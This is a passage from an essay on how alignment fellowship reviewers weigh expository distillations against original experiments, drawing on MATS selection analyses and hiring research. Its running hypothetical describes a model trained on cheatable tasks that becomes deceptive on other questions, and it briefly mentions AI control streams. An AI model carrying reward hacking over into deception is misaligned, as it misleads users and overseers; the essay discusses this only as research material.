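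Someone who has learned to pick a reader, find examples and cut is better prepared for this phase. But a distiller starts with a claim other people have already settled on. Suppose a researcher trains a model in three runs on tasks it can pass by cheating. The model gave deceptive answers 2% of the time before training, and 15%, 4% and 12% of the time after the three runs. She has to decide whether the rise is real, whether grading mistakes could explain it and whether to pay for more runs. Then she has to explain a result she only half believes. Nanda asks for evidence that would satisfy a sceptic, and tells researchers to write to inform rather than to persuade. Skill at smooth explanation can do harm here, because a neat story about the 15% run is easier to read than an honest account of all three.

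Some distillations show how a writer handles uncertainty. In the Pareto-efficiency post, the writer labels the last step of the argument more speculative than the rest and points out that the derivation establishes nothing about the agent's "probabilities" except that they add up to 1. A reviewer can check such qualifications against the source, and should give the most credit for any that the writer added where the source was overconfident.

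## How reviewers treat distillations in practice

Researchers who advise newcomers tend to recommend original empirical work over explanations of other people's, and applicants' accounts of their interviews suggest the same preference. Reviewers' actual choices are harder to determine. The most detailed statistics cover a single fellowship and don't record which applicants had written distillations.

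### What reviewers say they want

In his 2025 advice to newcomers, Nanda treats public research as the best credential they can have, and he applied the same principle when selecting applicants that year. He set them a 12-hour task in which they chose an interpretability problem and had to show what progress they had made and what they had learned. A distillation wouldn't meet this brief, but someone who had practised on distillations would have an advantage in showing what they had learned. Nanda told applicants that he valued communication skill and that they shouldn't rush the write-up, and he allowed up to two extra hours for the executive summary.

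A researcher at Timaeus, an organisation that studies how structure develops inside neural networks during training, advises newcomers to implement a paper and then attempt a small open problem. Neither step involves explaining anything to readers. He does say that a blog post influenced his own hiring. But blog posts can report original work as well as explain someone else's, so his experience supports writing in public more clearly than it supports distillation.

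In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Their organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise beginners, so they looked for people who could work with little supervision. They learned most from having worked with a candidate or from the endorsement of a colleague they trusted, and less from credentials, interviews or even publications. For technical research, they mostly wanted people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda.

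MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions, and one person conducted all the interviews. MATS also has an interest in the conclusion, since it offers newcomers a chance to work with established researchers. But the interviewees' reasoning applies to papers and distillations alike, because an employer can't tell from either how much supervision the writer needed.

MATS reports that more than 60% of fellows still considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme. Even if they were wrong about what employers wanted, a belief that common would lead newcomers to write papers instead of distillations.

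### Two applicants' accounts

An applicant to MATS's summer 2024 round interviewed with twelve mentors and received offers from five, an unusually high number. Mentors seemed most interested in two projects on the applicant's CV. One was a benchmark for unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model. The other was a set of tests of how well AI systems can act autonomously, worked on at METR, an evaluation organisation. Mentors asked little about conceptual work such as a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience.

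This account comes closest to a direct comparison, because the same mentors saw expository and empirical work by the same person. But a survey isn't a distillation, and the benchmark and the METR project may have been closer to the mentors' own work. Mentors also asked little about the applicant's software engineering, which most of them would consider relevant, so asking few questions about something doesn't prove they weren't interested in it.

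A successful applicant to the autumn 2026 round had no machine learning experience on their CV. Their original research was a paper on automated planning and two in mathematics, none of it about alignment. They applied to nine streams, each run by a mentor or group of mentors who choose their own fellows, and eight turned them down. The ninth, OpenAI's safety team, gave them a 25-minute interview, and they had the impression that an essay in their application was the main reason. The essay described an experiment in detail, including the models they would use and how intermediate results would change their plans. They advised later applicants not to propose a follow-up that a paper already suggests, because it shows no original thought.

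The interview began with the applicant presenting a paper they had received only the day before. This is a short distillation, and it avoids several problems with published ones because the interviewer knows how long the applicant had, can ask questions that the paper doesn't answer, and can compare several people on similar tasks. So a mentor who gives little attention to the distillations in a portfolio may still care about the ability to explain a paper.

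Both applicants regretted the time they had spent reading their interviewers' past papers. The interviews were mostly about research ideas, and some mentors had moved on to other subjects. Wentworth suggested that would-be adjuncts distill a researcher's public work. That makes sense for someone who wants to write for that researcher, but these two accounts give little reason to expect it to impress a mentor choosing research fellows.

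### The MATS selection analysis

MATS (2026) examined its own selection process in 31 short analyses, with an overview dated 10 May 2026. The analyses focus on the summer 2026 round (cohort 10.0) but go back as far as cohort 6.0. The overview is unsigned, but the writer probably worked for MATS, because they had access to mentors' private evaluations of fellows and made recommendations for the next round in the first person. The technical notes mention an instruction file of the kind programmers write for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which suggests Claude did some of the work.

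The tables are more reliable than the commentary. According to the commentary in MATS's *D4 — Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, for example, the policy applicants whom mentors chose scored visibly higher on a writing test than those they didn't choose, but both groups average 3.2 in the table.

In most of the analyses, the outcome is whether at least one stream put the applicant on its ranked list of people to supervise. Streams ranked 189 of the roughly 2,200 applicants. MATS uses AUC to measure how well a score predicts this outcome. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

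#### Research skills and everything else

On the empirical track, MATS combined the language model's grades into one score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied an applicant's research grade by 0.85 if their experience was adjacent to the streams' subjects and by 0.60 if it was distant. A good communicator can therefore outscore a good researcher from a distant field, but not one whose research is directly relevant. For example, among hypothetical applicants with 2 out of 4 for technical execution, one with 2 for research and 4 for soft skills would score 2.3. One with 4 for directly relevant research and 2 for soft skills would score 3.0, or 2.2 if the research were in a distant field.

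MATS chose these weights by judgement, so they show what its staff thought should matter. For MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?*, the analyst worked out which weights would best have predicted mentors' choices among 480 applicants, of whom streams ranked 65:

| Attribute | Weight MATS used | Weight fitted to mentors' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | 50% | 57% |
| Machine learning engineering | 17.5% | 0% |
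| Software engineering | 10.5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 23% |
| Soft skills | 15% | 5% |

If clear writing counted mainly as a soft skill, it did little to help applicants at this stage. The zero weight for machine learning engineering is more surprising, because experiments depend on that skill. The three technical grades may overlap so much that the model couldn't separate their effects. The fitted weights raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, well within the margin of error, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

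The scores leave a lot unexplained. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite had an AUC of 0.68 among the 791 empirical applicants whose applications reached mentors. The AUC was 0.82 for the whole empirical pool, but that figure is inflated because MATS had already used the score to decide which applications reached mentors.

#### Publications and other past work

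MATS recommends that reviewers keep scoring applicants' publication records. The main support is MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which analyzed cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. Among people who had already become fellows, the publication score contributed most to predicting who would publish afterwards. One sample had 21 fellows, 10 of whom later published, and the other had 87, 13 of whom did. People who have published papers would also be expected to publish more.

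The analysis provides less evidence on whether publications influence mentors' choices. For cohort 9.0, MATS averaged scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. This average predicted offers with an AUC of 0.72, but there is no separate figure for publications. In cohort 10.0, papers presumably counted towards research skills. The numbers are consistent with mentors favouring applicants with papers, but they don't show how much a paper helps.

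In MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of prior AI safety involvement that an applicant ticked on the form barely predicted their ranking (AUC 0.53). The analyst suggests asking applicants what they have built, published or contributed instead. A distillation would be a good answer, though reviewers would then compare it with other applicants' experiments.

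Referees made a bigger difference. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that 19.6% of the 250 applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were ranked, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. Some of the gap arises because people already working in the field had both better referees and better records. Among the empirical applicants who reached mentors, having such a referee predicted ranking with an AUC of only 0.57. Still, a distiller who works closely with the source's author may also gain a referee, who could help them more than the post does.

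MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that fourteen of Nanda's trainees failed the centralised second stage, but eight of them (57%) still ended up on a ranked list, mostly through his separate process. This suggests that a mentor who has seen someone do research will overlook an unimpressive application. The group is tiny, though, and Nanda had presumably seen promise in them when he took them on as trainees.

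#### The research-taste test

Researchers use "research taste" to mean the ability to choose promising questions and decide what to try next. MATS tested it with a fictional scenario about nanobots, in which applicants had to evaluate a possible research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives results for 393 people. Leaving out 24 whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools, they were as follows:

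| Grade on the test | Applicants | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 26 (47%) |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 49 (28%) |
| Near expectations | 91 | 19 (21%) |
| Below expectations | 50 | 6 (12%) |

Of the 100 ranked applicants in the table, 26% had the top grade, compared with 29 of the other 269, or 11%. The likelihood ratio for being chosen, which is not the same as being able, is therefore about 2.4 for the top grade. For the bottom grade it is about 0.4.

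The test's AUC was 0.63, about the same as the composite's 0.62 for the same people. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so the test seems to measure something the graded application misses. MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports a gain of 0.045 from using both (confidence interval −0.005 to 0.095). The mentors also appear to have known the results. If so, a high score may have caused some of the rankings it seems to predict.

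Most distillations require very little research taste, because the source's author has already chosen the question and decided when to stop. A distiller can show some taste by choosing a source that deserves more attention or explaining which of its open questions matters most.

#### What mentors thought afterwards

Mentors' choices indicate only what mentors value when they read applications. MATS also has mentors' later evaluations of the fellows they chose, which are hard to predict. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* shows that everything in the application together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in evaluation scores in three successive cohorts. Even these figures are probably too high, because with 57 fellows and five predictors, as in the first cohort, chance alone would explain about 9% on average.

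MATS reports that a standard coding test predicted admission in three cohorts, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, but had roughly zero correlation with mentors' later evaluations. Selection may have hidden a real relationship, since people admitted despite low coding scores probably had other strengths. Still, the result should make mentors less confident that what they look for in an application matters later.

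#### Whether the analysis can see distillations

None of the predictors reported in these analyses separates expository work from other past work. A distillation could have raised an applicant's research grade by showing understanding, raised their soft-skills grade by being clear, or made no difference. So the statistics show that mentors favoured people with strong research records, but they don't show that mentors preferred an experiment to a distillation of similar quality.

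MATS could test this by labelling which blog posts in past applications were distillations. Suppose that 100 of the 791 empirical applicants who reached mentors had written one. Streams ranked 19% of the 791, so if distillations made no difference, we would expect about 19 of those 100 to be ranked, and anything from about 11 to 26 would be consistent with no difference. The test could detect a large advantage or disadvantage, but it could easily miss a modest one. MATS would also have to account for the rest of each applicant's record, since beginners may be more likely to write distillations.

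### Readers' verdicts on the posts that followed 2022

Reviewers' expectations also depend on the distillations they have already seen. Wentworth complained about distillations that merely repeated their sources, and a later reviewer commented under his original post that the ratio of good distillations to poor ones was falling.

The call may have succeeded even if the proportion of good distillations fell. Suppose that people published 20 distillations in one year, 10 of them good, and 60 in the next, 15 of them good. Readers gained five more good explanations, but the proportion of good ones fell from a half to a quarter. A mentor who takes ten minutes to judge a post would have needed an average of 20 minutes to find each good one in the first year and 40 in the second. With hundreds of applications to read, the mentor might reasonably stop opening the distillations.

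That would be unfair to the people who wrote the 15 good posts. Once a mentor has read a post and seen that it is good, the number of bad ones matters much less. The falling ratio mainly hurts applicants whose posts appear only as a line on a CV, because the mentor will assume the posts are average.

Both verdicts are impressions, and neither Wentworth nor the commenter seems to have published a count. They were also judging whether the posts helped readers. A post that repeats an already clear source doesn't help readers, but its writer may have learned a lot from writing it.

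### Where explanation counts for more

MATS's policy tracks come closest to giving explanation formal credit. Graders there assess "analytical communication" in place of technical execution, alongside research skills. MATS's *B5 — Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that the communication grade had an AUC of 0.66 and the research grade 0.79 among 423 applicants, of whom streams ranked 32. Streams ranked none of the 91 applicants with low research grades, although about seven would have been ranked at the average rate. Good communication helped, but even in these tracks it didn't make up for weak research. MATS also gave some of these applicants a writing test, which had an AUC of just 0.53, though only 82 people took it.

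The hiring managers and others whom MATS interviewed about governance jobs put more emphasis on communication. Much of governance work is explaining technical issues to non-experts in meetings, memos and reports. The interviewees also saw growing demand for people who can manage research projects or turn technical findings into action. A distillation is a fairly direct sample of part of this work, especially if written for readers outside the field. The interviewees also wanted government experience, which a blog post can't provide.

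Empirical mentors differ. MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups streams by subject and estimates how each attribute affected an applicant's chances. In streams on AI control and oversight, which study how to supervise systems that may not be trustworthy, applicants with a soft-skills grade one standard deviation higher had about 1.6 times the odds of being ranked. In streams that test models for dangerous capabilities, the same difference in grade went with odds about a third lower. For interpretability, mathematics mattered most, and an increase of one standard deviation roughly tripled the odds. An applicant who had explained a difficult theorem correctly might therefore impress an interpretability mentor more than a mentor who tests for dangerous capabilities. But the estimates have no confidence intervals, and it would be rash to conclude that any mentor dislikes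 good communicators.

Outside alignment, some venues have reviewed expository work as a contribution in its own right. Distill, the journal that published "Research Debt", listed explaining existing results as a type of contribution on its referees' form, and referees rated an article's writing and diagrams as well as its correctness. Some of its best-known articles reported new research, though, including a series on the circuits inside image-recognition networks. The editors put the journal on indefinite hiatus in July 2021. They described burnout among the volunteers who ran it, and they had come to think that authors could usually publish such articles themselves. The hiatus began nine months before Wentworth's call, so the new distillers could not submit their work there.

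The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest machine learning conferences, opened a track for blog posts in 2022. Writers discuss earlier work, for example by summarising it, offering new intuitions or pointing out its shortcomings. Referees decide which posts to accept. An accepted post gives a mentor some assurance that people with relevant knowledge have checked it, which a score on LessWrong doesn't. The track suits explanations of machine learning papers better than those of conceptual alignment posts, which ICLR's referees may not know.

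Reviewers have the most reason to value a distillation when the job is to explain research, as it was for AISafety.info's fellows and would be for Wentworth's adjunct distillers. Theoretical research is an intermediate case. PIBBSS praised Magdalena Wache's distillation, but she had also helped develop the theory.

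## Reasons for rating original empirical work higher

Most reviewers who explain their choices say they want people who have run experiments. The MATS data are consistent with this preference but don't prove it. Five arguments could justify the preference, though some are much stronger than others and some apply only to certain jobs.

### Experiments resemble the job

The first argument relies on a finding from occupational psychology:

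1. People who do well on a sample of a job tend to do well in the job itself.
2. An experiment is a sample of an empirical researcher's job, while a distillation is a sample of a different activity.
3. So a good experiment predicts good research better than a good distillation does.

Psychologists have tested the first premise with work sample tests. *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity* (Roth et al., 2005) defines these as tests in which people perform selected tasks that closely resemble those of the job. The procedure is standardised, and experts in the occupation help to design the scoring. A test's validity is the correlation between its scores and ratings or other measures of how well the same people do their jobs. It is 0 if the scores are unrelated to performance and 1 if they predict it perfectly.

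Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, re-examined a set of validity figures that psychologists had relied on since 1998. These are some of their results:

| Selection method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
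| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

The last column restates the revised estimate for two people picked at random, assuming that scores and performance follow bell curves. A coin toss would give 50%.

Several of the estimates fell because earlier analysts had overcorrected them. People who already have a job are more alike than the people who applied for it, which lowers the correlations researchers measure among them. Analysts scaled the correlations up to compensate, but they took the size of the correction from studies of applicants and also applied it to studies of current employees, where Sackett and colleagues showed that this effect is usually small.

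The work sample estimate fell for a different reason. The old figure came from a 1974 review in which Roth and colleagues found several faults. Some of its studies had left out the middle third of scorers, which inflates a correlation. In others, the person who rated the employees' work had also given them the test or knew their scores, and six correlations from such studies averaged 0.69. The 54 studies that Roth's team accepted averaged 0.26, or 0.33 after allowing for the unreliability of the performance measures. Mentors should watch for the same problem when they draw on their own experience, because a mentor who chose a fellow for an impressive experiment and now remembers that fellow as a good researcher has rated both the work sample and the later work.

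So the first premise is true, but the relationship is modest. The figures also don't cover most of what an alignment reviewer wants to know.

None of them describes a portfolio. In a work sample test, everyone does the same tasks under the same conditions, whereas applicants choose what goes into a portfolio, take as long as they like and get whatever help they can find. The 1998 list did include two methods closer to what alignment reviewers do: scoring people's past training and experience (estimated at 0.45) and trying them out in the job (0.44). Sackett and colleagues set both aside for lack of information. The first estimate came from five studies in a technical report that they could not obtain, and the second from a 1972 report on the petroleum industry.

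The evidence on work samples also comes almost entirely from current employees, who were tested in 53 of the 54 studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, add that work samples and job knowledge tests don't suit jobs that people learn after being hired. A fellowship for newcomers is partly such a job. Studies have long found that cognitive ability predicts success in training well, though nobody had yet rechecked their figures for the same overcorrection.

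Results also vary between workplaces. The estimates for work samples imply a validity between about 0.21 and 0.45 in four out of five settings. All the figures are for overall performance, with no separate figures for having good ideas, finishing projects or writing clearly.

A distillation is more like a job knowledge test than a work sample of experimental research, since the writer has to show that she understands something the job requires. Job knowledge tests have a higher estimate than work samples, at 0.40. The gap is too small to matter when both methods vary so much between settings, and according to *What Do We Know About Job Knowledge Tests?* (2025), the evidence for these tests has come mainly from one very brief meta-analysis more than 30 years old. Still, nobody can cite this research to show that experiments predict better than distillations.

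Research on job knowledge tests suggests that a distillation should be about something the job needs. Sackett and colleagues report an average uncorrected correlation of 0.22 between test scores and job performance across 164 studies, some of which used tests that had little to do with people's work. In the 59 studies that used tests written for the job, the average was 0.31. A team that measures dangerous capabilities should probably give more weight to an explanation of an evaluation method than to an equally good explanation of a theorem about Pareto-efficient agents.

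The main objection to the argument is to its second premise. Empirical researchers also read papers and explain results, and some people in the field do little else. Suppose a junior researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and running experiments, 14 reading and writing, and 6 in meetings. A distillation then tests the writer on about a third of that job, though it would test them on nearly all of the work of one of Wentworth's adjunct distillers.

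This objection holds for jobs that consist mostly of explaining. It is much weaker for a distiller who wants an empirical job, because a properly written-up experiment is evidence of ability at the reading and writing as well as the other 20 hours of work. Its author had to understand the earlier work and then explain a new result. The experiment has less of an advantage when the write-up is a page of unexplained graphs, as beginners' write-ups sometimes are. Otherwise, an empirical reviewer has good reason to prefer the experiment because it is more like the job.

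### Original work requires more choices

A researcher has to decide what question to ask, what to compare the result with, and when to stop. People who explain a finished paper inherit all three decisions from its author. Reviewers looking for good research judgement will therefore probably learn more from work in which the applicant had to use it.

The value of an empirical result can depend on the choice of comparison, or baseline. Suppose a student finds a way to adjust a language model's internal activity so that it answers truthfully 72% of the time instead of 60%. She then tries adding "answer truthfully" to the prompt instead, and the figure is 75%. Her method works, but nobody has a reason to use it. A student who didn't think of the second test would have published the first result with confidence. A distiller can explain why the comparison matters, but the finished paper already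 includes it, so her post doesn't show whether she would have thought of it herself.

Deciding when to stop experimenting is just as easy to get wrong. Suppose a student runs five independent versions of an experiment to look for an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. If she stops at the first exciting result and doesn't mention the earlier attempts, she will mislead her readers and, quite possibly, herself.

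However, a beginner's mentor often makes these choices. Fellows commonly work on a question their mentor suggested, and a good mentor will ask about a missing baseline. Readers of the published paper then can't tell who made its sound decisions.

Help from a mentor can make good choices much weaker evidence of ability. Suppose that 40% of able beginners and 10% of the others would choose a good question and the right baselines unaided. If a reviewer knows that an applicant worked alone, good choices have a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that 90% of both groups make good choices when they have a mentor, and that half of each group had one. Overall, 65% of able beginners and 50% of the others will have made good choices, so the ratio is only 1.3 for a reviewer who can't tell who had a mentor.

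The argument therefore holds for independent projects and for tasks like Nanda's, where applicants chose the problem themselves. It is weak for papers from a fellowship, unless the reviewer finds out who decided what. The reviewer can ask about a decision the applicant made against the mentor's first suggestion, or about an experiment the applicant dropped, because people who made the decisions can usually describe the alternatives. A referee who supervised the project can confirm the answer.

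### Reviewers can check code and data

The third argument is that reviewers should rely more on work they can verify, which favors experiments over distillations. When an applicant publishes code and data, anyone can repeat the analysis and see whether they get the same numbers. A distillation offers no such test of its writer's understanding. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, a researcher at Timaeus advises beginners to write up the results of their first small projects and put the code in a public repository, so that they have something to show people who might pay them for such work.

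A reviewer who knows the source paper can often check a distillation much faster than original empirical work, though. Reading 3,000 words takes about 15 minutes, and a specialist will notice a wrong example while reading. Getting a stranger's code to run can take an afternoon, and repeating the training may take more computing time than the reviewer is willing to pay for.

Rerunning the code also checks less than it seems to. Suppose an applicant reports a lie detector that is right on 81% of 1,000 test questions, but 600 of those questions were also in the training data by mistake. The detector gets 98% of the repeated questions right and 55% of the new ones, or 81% overall. A reviewer who runs the code will get 81% too. On new questions, the detector is hardly better than guessing if half the statements are lies, but only someone who compares the test questions with the training data will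 discover this.

The objection holds for a single reviewer with limited time. With hundreds of applications to read, few mentors will rerun anything, and a specialist learns more from fifteen minutes with a distillation than with a repository. The argument still has some force for other reasons. Anyone can find errors in published code, so people who know that their results are shaky have a reason not to publish it. The code also shows directly how the applicant programs, and a reviewer can learn something about that by reading it for ten minutes without running it. A reviewer who doesn't know the source has no quick way to check a distillation, but can at least see whether a repository contains tests, random examples of the data and instructions that make sense.

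### The average distillation is poor

Beginners are often told to write distillations, so many distillations are first attempts. On this argument, reviewers who see only the word "distillation" on a CV are right to assume the post is average and discount it.

An obvious objection is that rating all distillation posts lower penalises the best writers for the work of the others, and that a reviewer could avoid this by reading the post. Suppose that 100 applicants list a distillation and 20 of them are able. Of the able applicants, 75% have written an excellent post, compared with 10% of the rest. A reviewer who reads none of the posts has to give each applicant a 20% chance of being able. A reviewer who reads them all finds 23 excellent posts, 15 of them by able applicants, so each writer of an excellent post has a 65% chance of being able. For the other 77 applicants, the chance is about 6%.

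Reading the post doesn't completely remove the discount, because the prior still matters. If only 10 of the 100 applicants had been able, an excellent post would raise the estimate only to 45%. But a reviewer can usually learn much more about an applicant's experience from the rest of the application than from the word "distillation". A reviewer who has already taken that experience into account counts the same fact twice by marking the post down because beginners tend to write distillations.

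Employers have less reason than applicants to worry about this unfairness. In *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, the Timaeus researcher makes a similar point about coding tests, which is that wrongly rejecting somebody generally harms an employer much less than wrongly hiring somebody. If an unsuitable fellow does a mentor three times as much harm as a suitable one does good, the mentor should accept only people with at least a 75% chance of being suitable. Even the writers at 65% fall short of that, so the mentor would need an interview or a work test before offering them a place.

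Discounting a distillation post is reasonable only during a 30-second first look, before the reviewer has read it. A reviewer who does so should also discount an unread "independent research project", because advisers now tell beginners to reimplement papers and try small open problems, and many of those projects will be poor too. An applicant can help by adding a checkable fact to the CV line, for example that the source paper's author links to the post.

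### Research rewards novelty

The last argument is that alignment researchers need new results. A distillation contains none, so it contributes less than even a small new finding, and reviewers should reward it less.

This confuses how much a piece of work is worth to the field with what it shows about the person who did it. Suppose two students apply the same test for deception with equal care, each to a different model. The first model behaves as everyone expected, but the second lies in a way no researcher has seen before, and the paper about it gets a lot of attention. The second student has made the larger contribution, but that gives a mentor no reason to prefer her. Similarly, a clear post that saves 5,000 readers an hour each may be worth more than most new experiments and still reveal little about whether its writer could run one.

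Rewarding surprise can even favour applicants who made an error or got unlucky. Suppose researchers test 100 surprising ideas, of which 10 are true, with methods that detect 80% of true effects and wrongly confirm 5% of false ones. On average, they will announce 8 real discoveries and 4.5 mistaken ones, so 36% of the announcements will be wrong. If they use the same methods to test 100 unsurprising ideas, of which half are true, only about 6% of the announcements will be wrong.

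A new result is better evidence of understanding because it is harder to copy, but that is no reason to prefer an important result to a minor one that took the same skill. A grantmaker who is paying for results may care about their importance for its own sake. For anyone who has to predict what an applicant will do next, the argument from importance is the weakest of the five.

### Four applicants

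The arguments support different conclusions when a reviewer compares actual pieces of work. For example, four applicants with similar backgrounds might each have spent about six weeks on the invented paper about cheating on programming tasks, in which deceptive answers to unrelated questions rose from 2% to 15%.

- **Ruth wrote an excellent distillation.** She explains one task and the grading with new examples. She also works out when the effect should disappear: if a label marks the programming tasks as a game, the model has less reason to carry the habit over to other questions. She describes an experiment that would test this, but did not run it.
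- **Tomas ran an original experiment with a serious flaw.** He trained a model to cheat on mathematics problems, and its deceptive answers rose from 3 in 100 to 12 in 100. The rise is unlikely to be chance. But he didn't train a second model on the same problems without the cheating, so any further training might have had the same effect. He announces that cheating in mathematics makes models dishonest.
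- **Hanna replicated the paper carefully.** Her three training runs gave 8%, 9% and 10% instead of 15%. She looked for the reason and discovered that the original grading instructions counted refusals to answer as deception. With those instructions her average rose from 9% to 13%, and she says that she can't explain the rest.
- **Idris explained the paper and added one experiment.** His explanation is sound but less readable than Ruth's. He wondered whether some "deceptive" answers were honest mistakes. The authors had released their model, so he took the 150 deceptive answers from a set of 1,000 and asked the same questions again with four options to choose from. The model picked the right option 105 times. Allowing for lucky guesses, he estimates that it knew the answer in about 90 cases, which would make the rate of real deception nearer 9% than 15%.

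A reviewer who reads all four pieces should not conclude that Tomas's project is the most impressive. It looks that way on a CV because it is the only one that could be described as entirely original research.

#### An empirical role

For a junior role on an existing research agenda, the reviewer should prefer Hanna. She trained models, got an unexpected number and found most of the cause, which is what she would do in the job. She didn't choose the question, but she wouldn't have to in this role. Her work is also the best evidence that she doesn't fool herself, since she published a smaller effect than the one she was trying to reproduce and admitted that part of the gap remains unexplained.

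Idris comes a close second, and he should come first if the mentor expects fellows to find their own questions. His experiment required far less engineering than Hanna's, but he noticed a weakness in the paper and found an easy way to measure it. He also gives the reviewer two kinds of evidence. Suppose a work sample has a validity of 0.33, a test of knowledge has 0.40, and scores on the two correlate at 0.3 (I invented this last figure). Adding the scores with equal weight would give a validity of 0.45, higher than either alone.

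The hard choice is between Ruth and Tomas. Ruth's application lacks evidence that she can program, but a coding test can check that in an hour or two. Tomas has built something that runs, and many empirical mentors would pick him for that, but his piece contains evidence against his judgement, and judgement is harder to test than programming and slower to improve. The reviewer should therefore give Ruth the coding test and put her third if she passes. Before turning Tomas down, the reviewer should ask him what he would expect to see in a model trained on the same problems without any cheating. If he sees the difficulty at once and can say how he would redo the study, he should move ahead of Ruth, because he may only have lacked supervision, which a mentor can provide.

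#### A theoretical role

Ruth should come first here because she worked out when the claim would fail. Theoretical researchers spend much of their time doing that, and it is far harder to fake than paraphrase. If her post had only restated the paper, however well, Idris would be the better choice, because he had to think about what "deceptive" means to separate lies from mistakes. Hanna's patience would be useful in any job, but her project shows little about how she handles an abstract argument. Tomas drew a general conclusion that his evidence didn't support, and a theorist has fewer experiments that could reveal such a mistake.

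If the role is heavily mathematical, none of the four pieces is enough. The reviewer should ask Ruth and Idris to prove something, or to explain a proof and say which assumptions it needs.

#### A communication role

For a job explaining research to other people, the resemblance argument favours the distillation, and Ruth is again the first choice. Idris would be a good second, and might be the better hire if the readers are mostly researchers, because he would question the results he had to explain. Hanna's honesty about what she couldn't explain also counts for a lot, if her report is readable. Tomas is the riskiest choice here because his readers often couldn't spot a missing control and would repeat his claim without correcting it.

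But Ruth's post took her six weeks, and the job may require a clear page within a day. The reviewer can give Ruth and Idris the same unfamiliar paper, allow them a day each and mark the results without knowing who wrote which. That would be a real work sample test, and it would also show how each writes about a paper they didn't choose.

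## When a language model can write the explanation

Ruth spent six weeks on her distillation of the cheating paper. An applicant who doesn't understand the paper could use a current language model to produce a readable explanation of it in minutes. A reviewer who sees only the finished post may not be able to tell which way it was written.

### Why a cheap signal stops working

In economics, a signal is something people do that reveals a quality others can't observe directly. It works only while weaker candidates find it harder to produce. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) builds on Michael Spence's 1973 model, in which more effort would improve anyone's chances, but only the more able find it worthwhile.

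Suppose a good distillation takes an able applicant 30 hours and a less able one 120, and both would spend up to 60 hours to improve their chances of a fellowship. Only the able applicant writes one. Now suppose a language model cuts the times to 2 and 8 hours. The post is still four times as much work for the less able applicant, but both now think it worth writing, so a reviewer can no longer distinguish them by whether they wrote one.

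In the earlier example, 60% of able applicants and 10% of the others could write a given piece, and seeing it raised the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an applicant was able from 20% to 60%. If a language model lets 90% of able applicants and 60% of the others produce something that looks just as good, the likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. Out of 100 applicants, 18 able ones and 48 others can then produce such a piece, so seeing one raises the estimate only to about 27%.

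Applicants who write without a model are also worse off, because the reviewer can't tell them apart from those who use one. If half of each group uses a model, 75% of able applicants and 35% of the others will have a good post. The ratio is then about 2.1, so a good post raises the estimate to 35%, even for someone who wrote every word herself.

Checking the hard parts of a post helps a specialist spot writers who don't understand the research, but less than it used to. A writer who once had to find an example to copy can now ask a model for a new one. That example may be wrong, so a specialist can still catch writers who don't check it.

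### Evidence from freelance hiring

Galdin and Silbert studied written job applications on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for short online tasks. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal, much like a cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the site added its own tool for writing proposals, and employers could not see who had used it.

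The researchers had a language model rate how well each proposal fitted the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. The scale gave most weight to signs that the worker had read the job description and understood the task. Proposals that workers had copied almost unchanged from their own earlier ones got no credit for such signs. The researchers measured effort by the time between opening the job description and applying, which employers also could not see.

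| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Increase in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point on the scale | 1.7 percentage points | None |
| Increase in that chance when the worker had spent twice as long applying | 3.5 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |

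The last two rows cover only workers who were hired. Time spent on an application still predicted good work, but the text no longer did. Proposals from the site's tool averaged 11.9 on the scale, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Workers who spent longer on the tool's proposals tended to get slightly lower ratings. The later figures come from only 1,659 hires, but even the upper end of the margin of error, about half a percentage point per point on the scale, is far below the earlier figure.

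Employers seem to have noticed this. Among the applications they probably looked at, those that scored three points higher on the scale were 30–40% more likely to lead to a hire before ChatGPT, but only about 10% more likely after the site introduced its tool. The average job also attracted 63 applications in the later period, up from 29, so employers had more to read.

To estimate the harm, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals conveyed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation removes proposals completely, these figures don't measure what has happened on the site.

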